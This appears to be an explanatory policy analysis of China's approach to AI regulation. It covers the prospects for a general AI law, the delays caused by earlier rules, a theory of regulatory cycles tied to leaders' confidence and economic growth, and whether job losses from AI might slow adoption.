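China still had no national law devoted to AI in November 2026, Caixin reported. Officials and scholars had discussed a comprehensive law during the crackdown, but after ChatGPT appeared, the government put it off and made smaller changes to existing rules.

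The government has recently shown more interest in a general AI law. In March 2026, Justice Minister He Rong promised faster research on AI legislation. The NDRC said in July that it would speed up work on an AI law, and the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng said on 3 November that the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. Three days later, lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China still had no general AI law at that point.

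A general AI law would not necessarily slow developers down. Two legal scholars interviewed in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) wanted lawmakers to start by removing legal barriers to AI development and filling gaps on data, intellectual property and liability. They favoured sector-specific rules first, then a comprehensive law once conditions allowed. Clearer rules on training data, for example, could let a developer start a project its lawyers had held up.

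The scholars also wanted lawmakers to turn some existing rules on algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-level law, which would make them easier to enforce. The effect on release times would depend on which tests the law required. A company that already passes the CAC's content review might need no extra time if the law only repeated that review, but it might need months if it also had to test how its agents behaved over long tasks.

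### How long were the delays?

| Measure | Effect on AI | Delay | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rules, 2023 | Held back public launches | At least four months for Baidu | Content |
| Investment warnings, 2025–26 | May have stopped some data centres | No visible national effect | Waste |
| Travel and investment limits, 2025–26 | May have cost developers money or contacts | Unknown | Loss of technology |
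| Labelling rules, 2025 | Added work for companies | None known | Fake content |
| Exam shutdown, 2025 | Turned off some AI functions | Four days | Cheating |
| Companion rules, 2026 | Led companies to withdraw custom agents | Open-ended | Dependency and self-harm |

The four-month delay in 2023 held back public use of AI more than its capability. Baidu could keep training its model while it waited, but it had fewer users to learn from and earn money from.

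The strictest limits also mostly did not apply to AI Plus. The AI companion rules exclude work and research, and the chatbot rules cover services for the public, so neither does much to restrict a factory that uses AI to plan production. The state can therefore hold back a consumer app while urging factories to adopt the same underlying model. Warnings such as those about OpenClaw were more relevant to AI Plus because they concerned agents in offices, but they did not stop local governments from promoting agents.

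Unlike the rules in the table, officials' advice to DeepSeek to use Chinese chips was meant to promote self-reliance, but it may have held back capability more than any of them did.

### Do leaders tighten control when they feel strong?

In Singer and Sheehan's theory of cycles, both leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy help explain tighter control. Strong growth makes the economic harm from control easier to bear, while weak growth gives leaders a reason to loosen control. The table applies both factors to the four periods Singer and Sheehan describe.

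| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese technology | Economy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Loose |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | Tight |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Looser |
| Since early 2025 | Strong again | Weak | Mixed |

The theory fits the 2023 change well. By June, youth unemployment had reached 21.3%, which added to the shock of ChatGPT. In July, the CAC published the softer version of its chatbot rules.

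After DeepSeek's success, the two parts of the theory led to different predictions about regulators. If confidence mattered most, they would write stricter rules and approve fewer products. If the weak economy mattered most, they would leave companies alone. If both mattered, they would tighten control where it would do little harm to growth and stay relaxed elsewhere.

Earlier periods offer some support for the view that leaders' confidence matters more than economic growth. Control was loose between 2017 and 2020, when growth was healthy but leaders thought China was still catching up. Officials also stopped Ant's listing in 2020, even though the economy did poorly that year. If confidence does matter more, control should have tightened after DeepSeek released R1. But three earlier periods are too few to settle the question.

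Events in 2025 and 2026 best fit the mixed prediction. Officials tightened their control of researchers, foreign money and emotional chatbots, but they also pushed AI into factories, narrowed the rules for companion chatbots before publishing them and called for fewer on-site inspections of companies. In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan similarly wrote that Chinese developers' progress had probably emboldened regulators, but not enough for them to burden companies with many new requirements.

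This is only a modest success for the theory, because a prediction of some tightening and some loosening is hard to get wrong. The individual measures also have simpler explanations. Governments can worry about AI companions without going through China's cycle of confidence. California passed a law on them in October 2025, with a reminder to take a break after three hours, compared with two in China. China also had a long record of limiting children's use of video games. The restrictions on American investment followed the Manus deal, and officials could have imposed them because they felt threatened by American companies rather than because they felt strong.

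A better test would be a case where control was economically costly. If regulators made popular coding tools wait six months for approval while the economy was weak, the economic part of the theory would be in serious doubt. If the economy recovered and regulators still avoided costly new rules, the theory as a whole would look weaker.

### Could job losses force a slowdown?

Singer argues that AI Plus could cause serious trouble for China's leaders if it succeeds, because social unrest could grow faster than the state can manage if AI spreads through the economy faster than people can find new work. Singer is particularly worried about graduates of good universities, who may find that AI has transformed their field while they were studying. Leaders who feared protests might slow the campaign down, although Singer does not claim that they will.

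The number of workers dismissed depends on how fast a company adopts AI, as well as on how many jobs AI can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 call-centre clerks, AI can do the work of 600 of them, and 100 clerks leave by choice each year. If the company introduces AI over six years, it can stop hiring and dismiss nobody. If it does so over two years, only 200 clerks will have left by choice, and it will have to dismiss another 400.

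Officials know that AI poses risks to employment. The AI Plus Opinions call for assessing them, and Singer mentions a rumour that the NDRC is commissioning a large study of AI's effect on the labour market. In July 2026, according to the technology news site IT Home (IT之家), NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said China should respond actively to AI's effects on jobs and incomes. Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

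These steps do not yet protect anyone's job. An assessment slows AI down only if a bad result can postpone a rollout, and there is no clear example of this. Officials could also respond to a bad result by retraining workers or changing university courses, which would let AI spread at the same pace. Singer accepts that AI may create many new office jobs that analysts cannot yet imagine.

The usual Chinese reply to calls for caution is that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Sheehan notes that scholars and policy advisers often use this party phrase when discussing AI, and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan used it as the title of an analysis of the softened chatbot rules. The argument is partly about falling further behind the United States. It also applies to unrest, because a weak economy leaves young people without jobs even if AI replaces no workers.

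The reply is a strong argument against stopping AI but a weaker one against slowing it, because the call-centre company can still use AI if it takes six years instead of two. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much growth China would lose through a slower rollout and how quickly AI creates new jobs. Singer's fear is probably exaggerated if those jobs come within months, but if they take a decade, slower adoption could keep more people in work in the meantime.

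A slowdown to protect jobs would not necessarily make AI systems safer. Officials might keep an accurate AI customer-service agent out of a call centre because it would replace hundreds of clerks, but allow an unreliable AI system into a control room because no jobs would be lost there.
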